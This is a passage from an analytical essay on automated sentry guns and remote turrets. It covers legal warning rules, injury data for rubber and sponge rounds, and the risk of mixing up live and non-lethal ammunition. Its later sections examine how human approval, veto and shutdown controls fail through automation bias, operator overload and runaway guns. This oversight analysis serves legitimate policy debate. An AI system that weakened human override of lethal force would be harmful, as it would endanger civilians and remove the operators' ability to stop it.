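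Enemy soldiers who are still fighting have no general right to a warning, and Sparrow cites the usual view that an attacker need not offer them a chance to surrender first. However, Article 57 of the protocol requires effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances don't permit it. It also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that their targets are not civilians. A spoken challenge can help with both duties, but only if the people within earshot can understand it.

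Policing has much stricter rules. The standard guide is the Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials, which a UN congress adopted in 1990. It isn't a treaty, but courts and governments often rely on it. It also covers soldiers who exercise police powers. Officers may use firearms against people only in narrow circumstances, chiefly to stop an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and only when milder means won't work. They may kill intentionally only when strictly unavoidable to protect life.

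Before shooting, police officers must identify themselves and give a clear warning that they intend to fire, with enough time for the person to respond. They may skip the warning if it would put them or others in serious danger or would plainly be pointless. A demand for a password doesn't meet this requirement, because the listener doesn't learn from it that a gun will fire if he stays silent. Even after a proper warning, police may not shoot a man who ignores it but threatens nobody.

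The rules of war govern attacks on an enemy during an armed conflict. Policing rules govern most other uses of force, such as stopping smugglers or guarding an airport in peacetime, and they still matter in wartime when soldiers deal with civilians who aren't taking part in the fighting. The same gun could fall under both if it fired at an assault team and then at a refugee. The Korean case is unusually unclear because the fighting ended in 1953 with an armistice but no peace treaty. Lawyers disagree about whether the two states are still in an armed conflict. Samsung Techwin also offered its guns for airports and power plants, where policing rules would apply in peacetime. Firing live rounds there when a timer ran out would be unlawful unless the person also posed a grave threat to someone's life.

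## Alarms and non-lethal rounds

A sentry gun whose countdown has run out doesn't have to fire live rounds. It can call a guard, make a loud noise or fire something softer than a metal bullet, and the SGR-A1 reportedly offers all of these. A mistake does less harm when the response is mild, but each response works only under certain conditions:

| Response | What it assumes | Can anyone undo it? | What happens to a harmless person |
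|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm to a guard | Someone receives it and can act in time | Yes | A guard arrives or looks through a camera |
| Spoken warning or siren | The person hears it and understands it | Yes | A fright |
| Very loud tone | The person can still move away or surrender | Usually, but hearing loss can be permanent | Pain, perhaps nausea |
| Rubber or sponge round | The distance, the aim and the ammunition are all right | A bruise heals, a lost eye doesn't | Anything from a bruise to death |
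| Live round | The person is a lawful target | No | Death or serious injury |

Many people would fail the voice challenge, the alarm and the non-lethal round for the same reason, as with repeated attempts at a code, so using them in sequence gives people fewer extra chances than it seems to. A deaf man who misses the challenge also misses the siren. When a rubber bullet hits him, he learns that someone is shooting at him but not what he is supposed to do. He will probably run, which the software may count as another sign of hostility.

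### Alarms and loud noises

An alarm protects the guard post only if someone receives it and can respond in time. If the strike team in Samsung Techwin's brochure needs three minutes to arrive, the alarm has to sound while a person walking toward the post is still about 250 metres away, or about 900 metres away if the person is running. An alarm at ten metres leaves seven seconds at walking pace, which is enough only for an operator who is already at the screen.

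Sounding the alarm early also causes more false alarms. In the example of 990 friends and 10 intruders, about 20 friends fail the check, so guards would make about 20 unnecessary trips. That is far better than 20 shootings, but guards who keep finding colleagues at the gate may start to respond more slowly.

Samsung Techwin's acoustic device is harsher than an alarm. According to sales claims in IFSEC Global's article, its tone can make intruders drop to the ground, but no test results accompany the claim. Sound strong enough to work at a distance is much stronger up close. By the inverse-square law, a tone of 120 decibels at 100 metres would measure 140 at ten metres, where even a brief exposure can damage hearing permanently. The tone would also drown out any reply, so it would have to stop before the gun could listen for a code again.

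### What the injury records show

Doctors call rubber bullets, sponge rounds and similar ammunition kinetic impact projectiles because they are meant to hit people hard without breaking the skin. The largest collection of injury data comes from Haar, Iacopino and colleagues (2017), in *Death, injury and disability from kinetic impact projectiles in crowd-control settings*. They searched the medical literature from 1990 to 2017, screened 3,228 articles and kept 26, which covered 1,984 injured people. Of these, 53 died and 300 had permanent disabilities. Among the survivors' injuries, 71% counted as severe, but the definition included any injury that needed professional care, even a cut that needed stitches.

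The severity of injuries depended heavily on where people were hit. Injuries to the head or neck caused 26 of the 53 deaths. Of 310 eye injuries, 261 ended in permanent blindness, while only seven of 738 injuries to arms and legs caused permanent disability. But one person died after air entered the bloodstream through a knee injury and blocked circulation in the lungs.

The 3% death rate in the studies listed by Haar and colleagues can't be applied to everyone hit by rubber bullets, because people with only a bruise rarely go to hospital and doctors are more likely to publish dramatic cases. This selection strongly affects the figure. One study covered 17 people, all of whom had died, while another recorded one death among 612 injured people. Three studies with a total of 107 people account for 36 of the 53 deaths, and the death rate in the other 23 studies was about 0.9%. More than half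 of the permanent disabilities also come from a single study of 154 people, all of whom were disabled. Haar and colleagues say that their data can't show how common such injuries are.

Many of the projectiles also contained metal, and those caused 237 of the 300 disabilities. A gun firing plain rubber or sponge rounds might do less damage, although Haar and colleagues consider the evidence limited.

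Newer records have the same gap. In *Kinetic Projectile Injuries Treated During Civil Protests in Los Angeles*, Pearl, Torbati and Geiderman (2021) describe 14 patients who came to one hospital within 48 hours, but we can't calculate an injury rate without knowing how many people the police hit. In *Risks and regulation of rubber scattershot in Switzerland*, Fierz (2024), a Zurich ophthalmologist, used public records to count 36 eye injuries since 1980. Her total is probably too low because Switzerland has no reporting system and some patients hid the cause from their insurers or employers.

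### Distance, aim and the ten-metre limit

A projectile is fastest when it leaves the barrel, so manufacturers set a minimum firing distance to let it slow down. But a greater distance makes it harder to hit the intended part of the body. *Lethal in Disguise 2* (2022), a report by the civil liberties network INCLO and Physicians for Human Rights, treats this as a basic conflict in the design. The wide, light shapes that keep a round from piercing skin also make its flight less predictable.

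The target can also move before the round arrives. The GL-06, a Swiss launcher, fires a single round at 85 metres per second. The round covers ten metres in 0.12 seconds, during which a runner moves about 60 centimetres. At 50 metres, even if the round didn't slow down, the runner would move three metres before it arrived. A shot aimed at someone's thighs can also hit their face if they duck.

Some police guidelines allow officers to aim non-lethal rounds at the torso, while others specify the lower legs. The torso is easier to hit but contains vital organs. *Verification and optimization of impact-response consistency in human thoracic targets*, a paper on testing chest injuries, cites a 2008 incident in Yunnan, China, in which rubber projectiles fired by police hit two people in the chest and killed them.

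The ten-metre limit in some accounts of the SGR-A1 is close to or below many published minimum distances. The figures below come from Fierz for the Swiss ammunition, and from INCLO and Physicians for Human Rights for sponge rounds and birdshot:

| Ammunition | Minimum distance | Within limits at ten metres? |
|---|---|---|
| GL-06 single round | 5 metres | Yes |
| GL-06 round pellets | 5 metres | Yes |
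| GL-06 hexagonal pellets | 10 metres | Only just |
| Sponge rounds in general | 10–15 metres | Only at the lowest figure |
| Cougar-56 pellets | 15 metres | No |
| Older Swiss rubber prisms | 20 metres | No |
| Metal birdshot, as used in India | 50 metres | No |

The limit makes sense only as a deadline for giving the code, so the challenge has to come much earlier. If the gun first asks for the code when a person walking towards it is ten metres away and allows five seconds, that person will be three metres away when it fires, which is closer than any minimum distance in the table.

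Firing from the correct distance doesn't make a round safe. Swiss authorities cleared rubber prisms for crowd control on the assumption that it takes 60,000 joules per square metre to pierce an eye, a figure derived from experiments on dead rabbits' eyes in the 1960s. At 20 metres the prisms deliver 39,000. But Fierz cites a calculation from a later study that human eyes have a 50% risk of rupturing at 36,000, although the threshold varies with the shape of the projectile. A blow can also destroy the retina without rupturing the eye, and Fierz reports that people hit from the supposedly safe distance have suffered severe loss of sight.

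Total energy is an even poorer guide to injury. A 1977 US Army study found that severe injury was very likely above about 120 joules for rubber balls about 2.5 centimetres wide. A pellet of birdshot leaves the gun with about 8 joules but can still kill at close range because it concentrates that energy on a tiny area.

Police officers under stress misjudge distances, whereas the SGR-1 has a laser rangefinder and could be programmed not to fire rubber rounds at anyone too close. The designer would then have to decide what the gun does within that distance. If live fire is the only option left, a lost soldier approaching to ask for help is in more danger as he gets closer.

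### Two kinds of ammunition in one gun

The accounts of the SGR-A1 don't explain how it would switch between rubber and live rounds. A light machine gun normally uses the force of each shot to load the next, and a weak rubber round may not supply enough. The sales literature quoted by IFSEC Global says that "the lethal or non-lethal weapon is installed for various missions", and that the mount takes different machine guns at the customer's request. Staff therefore seem to choose between lethal and non-lethal weapons before any intruder appears.

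A station that offered both live and rubber rounds could go wrong in three ways. Someone could load live rounds where the rubber ones belong. The operator or the software could select the wrong weapon. Or, with a single barrel, switching could take too long, because a person or mechanism must remove the chambered round and load the other kind. In a hypothetical four-second delay, a runner could cover 20 metres. A commander worried about that delay might keep live rounds loaded by default, which would defeat the purpose of having non-lethal rounds.

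No public record describes a mix-up of lethal and non-lethal rounds on a sentry gun. The best-documented case comes from policing, so it is only an analogy. Portland Police Bureau's *PPB Case #11-054666* records that on 30 June 2011 an officer in Portland, Oregon, fired four times at William Monroe, aged 20, with a shotgun he believed was loaded with beanbag rounds, which are small cloth bags of metal pellets. The rounds were lethal, and Monroe was seriously injured.

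The bureau had tried to prevent this mix-up by making the shotgun bright orange, the beanbag shells yellow and the lethal shells red. But according to the Portland Mercury, a local newspaper, the officer kept both kinds of shell in one bag, with binoculars between them. On his previous shift he had taken an ordinary shotgun for the first time in several years. He loaded the orange one before going on patrol and couldn't remember looking at the shells. He had never completed the bureau's required course for that weapon. Afterwards the bureau fitted its orange shotguns with special ammunition carriers, and the city paid a $2.3 million settlement.

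Monroe was in a mental health crisis and hadn't obeyed the officer's commands, so he was the sort of person a milder round should protect. The bureau's reviewers accepted the decision to shoot but criticised how the weapon had been loaded. They also criticised the officer for not noticing the louder bang and stronger recoil of live rounds. An operator in a bunker would feel no recoil and might not hear the shot.

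Different calibres are a better safeguard than different colours. A 40-millimetre sponge round doesn't fit in a 5.56-millimetre machine gun, so nobody can load one in place of the other. But it does fit some grenade launchers, and the unit South Korea tested in 2010 had a 40-millimetre launcher as well as a machine gun. If an army used that launcher for both sponge rounds and explosive grenades, the loading mistake made in Portland could happen again, with a worse outcome.

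Even rare mix-ups matter, because live rounds are so much deadlier. With invented figures, let a rubber round kill 0.5% of the people it hits and a live one 30%. If one "rubber" shot in a hundred is really live, the risk of death per hit is:

0.99 × 0.5% + 0.01 × 30% ≈ 0.8%

A 1% error in loading has raised the risk of death by about 60%.

### The turrets in Hebron and Al-Aroub

Israel has installed remotely controlled turrets that fire crowd-control ammunition. The New Arab's *Israel installs remote-controlled weapons system at Hebron checkpoint, alarming Palestinians* reported in September 2022 that one stood at a checkpoint on Shuhada Street in Hebron, in the occupied West Bank. The turret, made by the Israeli company Smart Shooter, can fire stun grenades, tear gas and sponge-tipped bullets.

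The Israeli army called its remote-controlled crowd dispersal system in Hebron a pilot and said it would not fire live bullets. It later added that the system would use only sponge-tipped bullets during the pilot, according to *Israeli Army Installs Remote-control Crowd Dispersal System at Hebron Flashpoint*, a Haaretz article reposted by AURDIP. In November, *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank* (McNeil, 2022) described a second site, a guard tower with two turrets above the Al-Aroub refugee camp. Residents said the turrets had repeatedly drenched the camp in tear gas.

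The maker describes these as approval-mode weapons. Smart Shooter's chief executive, Michal Mor, said a human selects both the target and the ammunition. Soldiers can lock a turret onto a particular part of a person's body, and software then adjusts for wind, distance and speed before the shot. The army argued that this lets soldiers aim at less sensitive areas, avoid bystanders and stay out of danger. The argument is plausible as far as aiming goes, but the reports contain no injury figures to test it.

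Issa Amro, a Palestinian activist in Hebron, objected that hundreds of people pass the checkpoint and that a technical failure could hurt many of them. He also feared that someone might misuse or hack the turret, and said the army was testing weapons on civilians. In Al-Aroub, residents told McNeil that the turrets fired without warning. If they are right, the turrets skip the first two steps of the SGR-A1's reported sequence, the challenge and the wait.

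The ban on live fire at these sites seems to be a policy rather than a technical limit. Smart Shooter advertises that its systems increase the "accuracy, lethality, and situational awareness" of small arms. Paul Scharre, a former US Army sniper at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told McNeil that automated systems could reduce violence because they aim better and have no emotions. But he thought that without international rules, such systems would eventually use deadly force.

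### Whether milder rounds save lives

Sparrow considers restricting an autonomous weapon's ammunition to avoid the problem of recognising surrender. He credits the idea to John Canning, an early participant in the American policy debate. Such a weapon might attack only other unmanned machines, only enemies who are firing at the time, or only the enemy's weapons, or it might carry only non-lethal munitions.

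Sparrow accepts that non-lethal munitions would kill fewer people who were trying to surrender. But he calls them "sub-lethal", because a rubber bullet can hit a temple or an eye socket and gas can suffocate someone with asthma. He concludes that people who have surrendered have a right not to be attacked, even with these weapons. The gun therefore still has to recognise surrender. Someone who judges weapons only by their results could count fewer deaths as a reason to use non-lethal munitions.

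He also objects that a weapon which attacks only people who are firing would lose much of its military value, since it couldn't attack troops who are moving or dug in. That matters less for a sentry gun, whose main job is to protect a post. The gun wouldn't fire on an intruder who crept past without shooting, but an alarm could bring guards to stop him.

The practical dispute is about how often people will fire. With the invented figures, switching from live to rubber rounds would reduce deaths unless the gun then hit people 60 times as often. Including the loading error lowers that threshold to about 38 times. Blindness and other injuries would increase well before that point.

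Some evidence suggests that milder weapons reduce harm. *Injury rates following conducted electrical weapons and other less-lethal force modalities* (Nielsen, Munkholm and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of police force. In one, a group of less-lethal weapons caused 51% fewer injuries than physical methods such as batons, dogs and wrestling. But that group included pepper spray and electric stun weapons as well as projectiles, so the result is weak evidence about projectiles alone. In another study, impact munitions were more than nine times as likely to injure someone as all other kinds of force. The review otherwise left out studies of rubber bullets, as well as injuries from officers confusing one weapon with another.

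On the other side, INCLO and Physicians for Human Rights say that the use of these projectiles against protesters has "rapidly accelerated" since 2016. Fierz suspects that underreporting of injuries encourages more liberal use, and describes a Swiss demonstration at which police fired 1,500 pellets into a non-violent crowd in 80 seconds. These accounts show police firing in situations where live bullets would have been unthinkable. They don't prove that milder weapons make police quicker to shoot, since there may also have been more protests.

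The effect of arming a sentry gun with rubber rounds depends on what they replace. During an assault, they might replace machine-gun fire, but on an ordinary night at the Korean border they would replace soldiers talking to a defector. Soldiers there have waited hours for a defector and then walked out to fetch him.

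## Operator override: approving, vetoing and stopping fire

The guards in the Korean crossings could see, hear and question the person in front of them, while a sentry gun's operator has a screen and a few controls. He can still correct a mistake that the code, countdown and alarm failed to prevent, but only if he learns of it in time and the gun responds to his commands.

### The steps of an override

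To stop a wrongful shot, the operator has to notice that the gun is about to fire, understand that the person is harmless, decide to intervene and give the command. The gun then has to execute the command. The chance that the override works is the product of each step's chance of success, given that the earlier steps succeeded.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an operator notices 90% of the occasions when the gun is about to fire, and judges the person correctly in 90% of those. He then decides and presses the button in time in 70% of cases, and the gun obeys 98% of his commands:

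0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.98 ≈ 0.56

In this example, the override prevents 56% of wrongful shots. If the gun always stopped on command, that figure would rise only to 57%. If the operator had enough time to act in 90% of cases instead of 70%, it would rise to 71%. Public descriptions of these guns usually cover only the operator's ability to stop them, which is the most reliable step in the example.

Delay is costly because machine guns fire so fast. The SGR-A1's K3 can fire up to about 1,000 rounds a minute, so if the operator takes two seconds to see that something is wrong and press a button, about 33 rounds have left the barrel. The American Bullfrog, an automated gun station, comes with a choice of four weapons, whose rates of fire Sengupta, in *Allen Control Systems to supply Bullfrog weapon systems to South Korea, UAE*, takes from the maker:

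| Weapon | Rounds a minute | Fired in half a second | Fired in two seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| M230, 30 mm cannon | 200 | 2 | 7 |
| M2, 12.7 mm machine gun | 600 | 5 | 20 |
| M240, 7.62 mm machine gun | 850 | 7 | 28 |
| K3, 5.56 mm, at its top rate | 1,000 | 8 | 33 |
| M134, six barrels, at its top rate | 6,000 | 50 | 200 |

An operator cannot react to the first shot quickly enough to protect the person it hits. A rifle bullet travels 200 metres in about a quarter of a second, which is roughly how long a person takes to press a button in response to an expected signal when there is no decision to make.

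A designer can limit the damage by making the gun stop after a burst of five rounds, or by alerting the operator several seconds before it fires. But a ten-second delay also gives an attacker time to run 50 metres.

### When the operator does nothing

A gun that receives no working command in time holds its fire in approval mode and shoots in veto mode. In the same invented figures, the mode therefore determines the outcome in 38% of cases, where the operator misses the alert, responds too slowly or gives an order that the gun doesn't obey.

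In approval mode, the gun shoots 6% of the harmless people its software selects, those whom the operator mistakes for attackers and condemns in time. It shoots 56% of the real attackers. In veto mode it shoots 44% of the harmless people and 94% of the attackers. Moving from approval to veto adds the same 38 percentage points to both groups, so the better choice depends on who is out there:

| Out of 100 people the software selects | Harmless people shot, approval mode | Attackers shot, approval mode | Harmless people shot, veto mode | Attackers shot, veto mode |
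|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 harmless, 10 attackers | 6 | 6 | 40 | 9 |
| 10 harmless, 90 attackers | 1 | 50 | 4 | 84 |

On a quiet night, veto mode hits about four more attackers and shoots 34 more harmless people. During an invasion, the emergency Velez-Green has in mind, it hits 34 more attackers and shoots about four more harmless people.

Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) also support the view that South Korea's SGR-1 gun works in approval mode. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* divides a weapon's work into navigation, movement, targeting and triggering, and classes the SGR-1 as autonomous in targeting but not in triggering. Like most academic descriptions of the gun, theirs relies on earlier publications rather than an inspection.

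### Stopping the gun remotely and by hand

Velez-Green describes two ways to shut down a gun in veto mode. A "soft-kill" is a signal the operator sends remotely, by wire or radio. A "hard-kill" is a manual control on the machine itself. He concedes that neither is likely to save the first victims, but he expects either one to prevent a massacre.

A hard shut-off works only if someone is near the gun. Velez-Green writes that the operators might watch several guns from a base in Seoul, 35 miles from the border. A soldier at the guard post could get there sooner, but he would have to walk up to a weapon that had just shot someone by mistake.

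A soft shut-off is much quicker, but it needs a working link and working equipment at the receiving end. If the stop signal goes to the same computer whose fault started the shooting, the computer may fail to act on it. Engineers can reduce that risk by wiring the signal directly to the gun's firing circuit.

Cutting the power to that circuit may not stop the gun. A worn or dirty machine gun can "run away", meaning it keeps firing after the gunner releases the trigger. Armies teach crews to stop a runaway gun by twisting or breaking the ammunition belt. An unmanned gun has nobody beside it to do this, so it would need a device that blocks the belt on command.

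### The accident at Lohatlha

On 12 October 2007 an Oerlikon GDF-005, an anti-aircraft gun with two 35-millimetre barrels, killed nine South African soldiers and wounded 14 during an exercise at the army's Lohatlha training centre in the Northern Cape. Writers on autonomous weapons often cite the accident because the gun can follow aircraft under computer control. Wired reported it under a headline about a "robot cannon".

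The cause is disputed. An army spokesman said soon afterwards that the gun had jammed and then opened fire uncontrollably. Richard Young, who ran a South African defence company that had worked on upgrades to such guns, told the press that he couldn't believe the fault was purely mechanical. He had seen one swing out of control several times during trials in the 1990s, knocking down the poles and rope that testers had put up to hold it. But in early 2008 a military board of inquiry blamed a small sheared pin in the mechanism that turns the gun. According to later accounts, the gun was in manual mode and firing at a target on the ground when it swung towards the neighbouring crews.

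The board had access to the wreckage and Young did not, so its explanation deserves more weight, although the defence force was investigating itself. If the board was right, the accident is poor evidence about machines that choose their own targets, though it helps show how hard it is to stop a gun.

It is unclear whether anyone could have intervened. Some newspapers reported that an officer tried to shut the gun down and failed while it emptied its magazines. Other accounts describe a short burst. The two barrels together fire about 1,100 rounds a minute, or 18 a second, and a burst of about a second would have ended before anyone could react. If the gun fired for longer, people standing next to it had time to use a hard shut-off and still couldn't stop it. Strong metal stops that keep the barrels from turning towards friendly troops would have protected the crews in either case, because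 they work without anyone making a decision.

### How often people give way to the machine

An operator who notices an alert in time may still accept the gun's output without checking it enough. Psychologists call this automation bias. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) measured a similar tendency in a simulated drone war in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*.

In their first experiment, 135 people each did 12 trials. In each trial, the participant saw eight grey pictures of places for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot, either physically present or projected on a screen, agreed or disagreed at random, though participants did not know this. They could then change their answer before choosing whether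 to fire a missile. Beforehand, the researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

Participants were right in 72.1% of trials before they heard from the robot. When it disagreed, they changed their answer 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell to 53.8%, barely better than chance. They reversed the decision about whether to kill in 61.9% of those cases. When the robot agreed, they kept their answer 98.8% of the time. A second experiment with virtual robots produced the same pattern.

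People still used some judgement. Based on the averages, they changed about 53% of their correct answers and 72% of their wrong ones when the robot contradicted them. They were also more willing to change "enemy" to "civilian" than the reverse.

Random advice is a harsh test, since a real classifier should be right far more often than chance, so people who follow it would usually do better. The task also tested memory for symbols, which isn't much like judging whether a man on a thermal camera is carrying a rifle. But it was realistic in not telling participants whether they had been right, since an operator at a guard post doesn't find out before he fires.

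Even partial deference would remove much of the benefit of approval mode. If the hypothetical operator approved the gun's choice of target half the time when he had rightly judged a person harmless, the gun would shoot 34% of the harmless people it selected in approval mode, instead of 6%.

Soldiers may be better than the public at judging how much to trust an algorithm. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Each person identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then revise the answer. The cadets' trust in the algorithm matched its merits more closely. However, the cadets were volunteers who received a little course credit for a survey that took a median of 12 minutes. Kahn and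 colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove military training made the difference.

The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) supports the same conclusion. Of the studies it collected, nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine had recruited online workers, who had no stake in the task and good reason to hurry. Where experts did work that resembled their own jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent. This is encouraging for guards, who have a strong reason to care about the answer, but it is not much of a guide to how carefully they check an alert at the end of a long, uneventful shift.

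Operators could check alerts less carefully as the software improves, because someone who has approved a hundred correct alerts in a row has little reason to study the next one closely. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

The opposite error is to reject a machine that is right, which Kahn and colleagues call algorithm aversion. They give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system identified the aircraft correctly and the crew overruled it. The US Navy's investigation made a narrower finding, that the system's data showed the airliner climbing while crew members reported that it was descending. In both accounts, the ship's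 crew made the decisive mistake.

### One operator and several guns

Sentry guns reduce the number of soldiers needed only if each operator watches more than one gun. Velez-Green gives the risk of overloading operators as a reason for veto mode, but that risk is also a reason to doubt that the veto is a reliable safeguard.

Suppose an operator needs ten seconds to examine an alert, and four guns raise alerts at the same moment. He finishes examining the first after ten seconds and the last after 40. In approval mode, the fourth gun holds fire until he has examined its alert. In veto mode, if each gun fires after 15 seconds unless he stops it, three of the four fire before he has finished examining their alerts.

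Cummings and Guerlain tested a similar limit in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007). They asked 42 US Navy personnel to supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirect them to urgent new targets, while also doing other tasks. With 16 missiles, the participants did significantly worse on three performance measures and understood the situation less well. The researchers suggested that performance drops sharply once an operator is busy more than about 70% of the time.

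The number of machines one person can handle depends heavily on how much attention each needs. Those missiles mostly flew themselves, but ground robots have needed far more attention. DVIDS's *Army advances human-machine integration tests to enhance, fight with combat units* (2024) describes a US Army exercise in which a platoon ran four robotic vehicles from two control vehicles. The soldiers found they needed a third control vehicle and used three in their next exercise. A colonel quoted in the U.S. Army's article of the same title said that some robots took two soldiers each, though the army wanted one soldier to control many. These are field reports, not experiments, and driving over rough ground is a large part of the work. A fixed gun doesn't need a driver, so an operator could probably manage several on a quiet night, but the limit would matter during an attack.

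### Whether air-defence crews still have control

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts make the broadest case against relying on the human veto in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021). They catalogued the automated functions of 28 air-defence systems and examined several shootings, including the downing of the Iranian airliner and those by Patriot crews in 2003. They argue that, over decades, the operator's job has shrunk from controlling the weapon to supervising it. The remaining job is very difficult because the operator must spot a fast machine's rare error within seconds, and most of what he knows about the target comes from that machine.

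Bode and Watts think human control is meaningful only if operators understand how the system selects targets and where it tends to go wrong. Operators also need to know what is happening around them and have the time and inclination to question the system's output. The Patriot crews lacked most of this. Bode and Watts also worry that, because armies have used such systems for so long without much protest, people may come to accept a token human role as enough for other weapons.

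Their cases are accidents, so they can't show how often operators stop a wrongful shot without it being reported. Some cases also fit less well than others. Little is publicly known about what the crew that shot down a Malaysian airliner over Ukraine in 2014 saw on their screens, and that case may have more to do with reckless people than with automation.

Defenders of veto mode reply that it can be safe in a narrow setting. A warship's last-ditch gun may have only a few seconds to hit an incoming missile, so requiring the crew to approve each shot could make the gun useless. Velez-Green makes a similar argument about border zones that civilians cannot enter. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) opposes autonomous weapons in ground combat but grants that they may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in well-ordered airspace, where there is little to confuse the sensors.

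The Patriot shootings count against that concession, because the Tornado was flying high in uncluttered airspace that the coalition controlled. An empty background makes an object easier to detect but does little to show whose side it is on. Veto mode is safest where almost nothing friendly or civilian can appear, and a commander has to keep checking that this is still true.

Ramos bases his case for human judgement on a mistake he made in August 2009, while leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan. They were 20 hours into a firefight when radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they shot at the wrong place and wounded two Rangers.

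Ramos concludes that humans should make such decisions using information from machines. His story also shows that a human approver can judge only as well as his information allows. The reports he received supported one another, but none included the location of his own men. An operator who approves a shot after seeing only the gun's image and the label the gun put on it is in a worse position than Ramos was, because he has only one source.

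### Overriding a refusal to fire

An operator override can stop a weapon, but it can also make the weapon fire when its software would have blocked the shot.

In *Governing Lethal Behavior* (2007), Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, set out a design for robots with an "ethical governor", software that checks every proposed use of force against the laws of war and the mission's orders, and blocks anything that breaks them. A human operator could override the software in either direction. Stopping a permitted shot would be simple. To force a forbidden one, the operator would have to complete a two-key procedure after being warned which rule the shot would break, and would take responsibility for the result.

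Making it harder to fire than to stop seems right, because a mistaken pause can more often be put right than a mistaken killing. The operator may also have information that the software lacks, for example that a man with his hands up is holding a detonator. But the override is hard to reconcile with Arkin's main reason for building the governor, which is that robots might obey the laws of war better than soldiers do because they don't act from fear or revenge. A frightened or vengeful commander is the person most likely to want to take a forbidden shot, and the design then relies on a warning to make him hesitate.

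A single override button that reverses whatever the gun is about to do can be dangerous, because the same press stops fire in one state and starts it in another. An operator who misreads the gun's state gets the opposite of what he wants. The order that brought the Patriot launchers to ready in 2003 went wrong in a similar way. Separate "stop" and "fire" controls avoid the problem, especially if "stop" always takes priority when someone presses both.

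The US Army's Spider is a networked anti-personnel mine whose units each hold six small grenade launchers and throw out tripwires. In approval mode, when someone touches a wire, a signal goes to a soldier at a control station, who decides whether to fire. The army had planned, but did not include, a "battlefield override" that would have let the soldier switch the unit so that the victim set it off with no human approval, like an ordinary landmine.

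Human Rights Watch objected in 2005 that this would turn Spider into the kind of weapon that the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits. The United States has never joined the treaty, but Congress took up the question, and the army later dropped the feature and fielded Spider with a soldier controlling it. In the feature's name, "override" meant overriding the need for a human decision. Spider also shows how little may separate the two modes, which would have used the same tripwires, grenades and electronics and differed only in a setting.

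### Claims of human approval in 2026

In July 2026 the US Marine Corps chose the Bullfrog to protect its units from drones. Defense News' *US Marine Corps turns to AI powered Bullfrog as drone threats expand* (2026) describes it as a station that detects and tracks drones and automatically aims an ordinary machine gun at them. The US Army and Navy already use it. The Marines are buying a version that weighs 300 pounds and carries an M240, under a $6.2 million prototype contract.

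Accounts differ on who decides when the Bullfrog fires, much as they do for the SGR-A1. According to TechSpot, the gun finds and tracks a target, then presents it to an operator, who must approve the shot. Sengupta, writing for the defence publisher Janes, calls the system "fully autonomous" with a human "on the loop", which normally means veto mode. Eric B's post on a firearms blog, *Marine Corps Pairs Autonomous M240 Turret w/ Expeditionary Air Defense*, lists autonomous and semi-autonomous modes but says a human authorises every engagement. In its announcement of the deal, the maker, Allen Control Systems, calls the gun an "autonomous weapon system" and does not mention an operator.

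The gun can also aim at people. TechSpot noted that the company's footage shows the gun switching from targets in the air to targets on the ground. The company then told The Register that the Bullfrog can identify and target people but has "robust software protections" against attacking them without human oversight. That is a clear public commitment, but it relies on software settings, which can change. The public cannot check whether a customer can switch the protections off, or whether they require a person to approve each shot or only to watch.

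The scope of each approval also matters. An operator who approves fire on a single drone has decided only about that target. If he approves fire on a swarm, or on everything in a sector for the next minute, the gun is close to veto mode for that minute, and both descriptions of the Bullfrog could be true. Veto mode is easier to justify against drones, which arrive fast and have nobody on board. It would be much harder to justify if the same setting stayed on when a person walked into view. South Korea's armed forces have also ordered the Bullfrog, according to Sengupta, though he doesn't say where they will use it.

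DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, similarly promised that a human would decide when its mobile robots fire. On 15 October 2026 it sent four driverless vehicles, three carrying drones, to search for targets at Fort Knox in Kentucky. An operator gave them an area to search after a simulated tip from satellite images. One vehicle scouted ahead while the others waited, and the trial ended with a simulated rocket strike on a target about 300 yards away. In Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*, DARPA's technical adviser Jason Gregory says that driving and detection are autonomous, but the robots "don't pull the trigger until a human says pull the trigger".

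OKdiario's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox*, which draws on the US Army's account, reports that each detection reaches the operator as a cropped image of what the robot has seen. Cropping helps the operator find the target quickly, but it can also remove evidence that would change his mind, such as children behind a man or a white flag beside him. Although Gregory said that the operator has full control over what to do about the things the robots see, the operator has less control over what they show him.

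In 2018 an American delegation told UN talks on autonomous weapons that an operator "only reflexively pressing a button to approve strikes" would exercise little, if any, judgement, according to Firlej and Taeihagh. The delegation was arguing that people can also exercise judgement through a weapon's design, not only at the trigger. TechSpot overstates the problem when it argues that the final press means little once software has selected, tracked and recommended the target. In Holbrook and colleagues' experiment, people still rejected the robot's random advice about four times in ten.

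Neither project has published the figures needed to judge how much the operator's approval means: how long he has to decide, how many alerts are false, and how often he refuses one. DARPA plans another trial in December with serving soldiers. That trial could measure how well human approval works, rather than only demonstrate it, if the organisers put civilians and friendly troops among the simulated targets and counted the refusals.

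## Who may give the override, and what happens when the link fails

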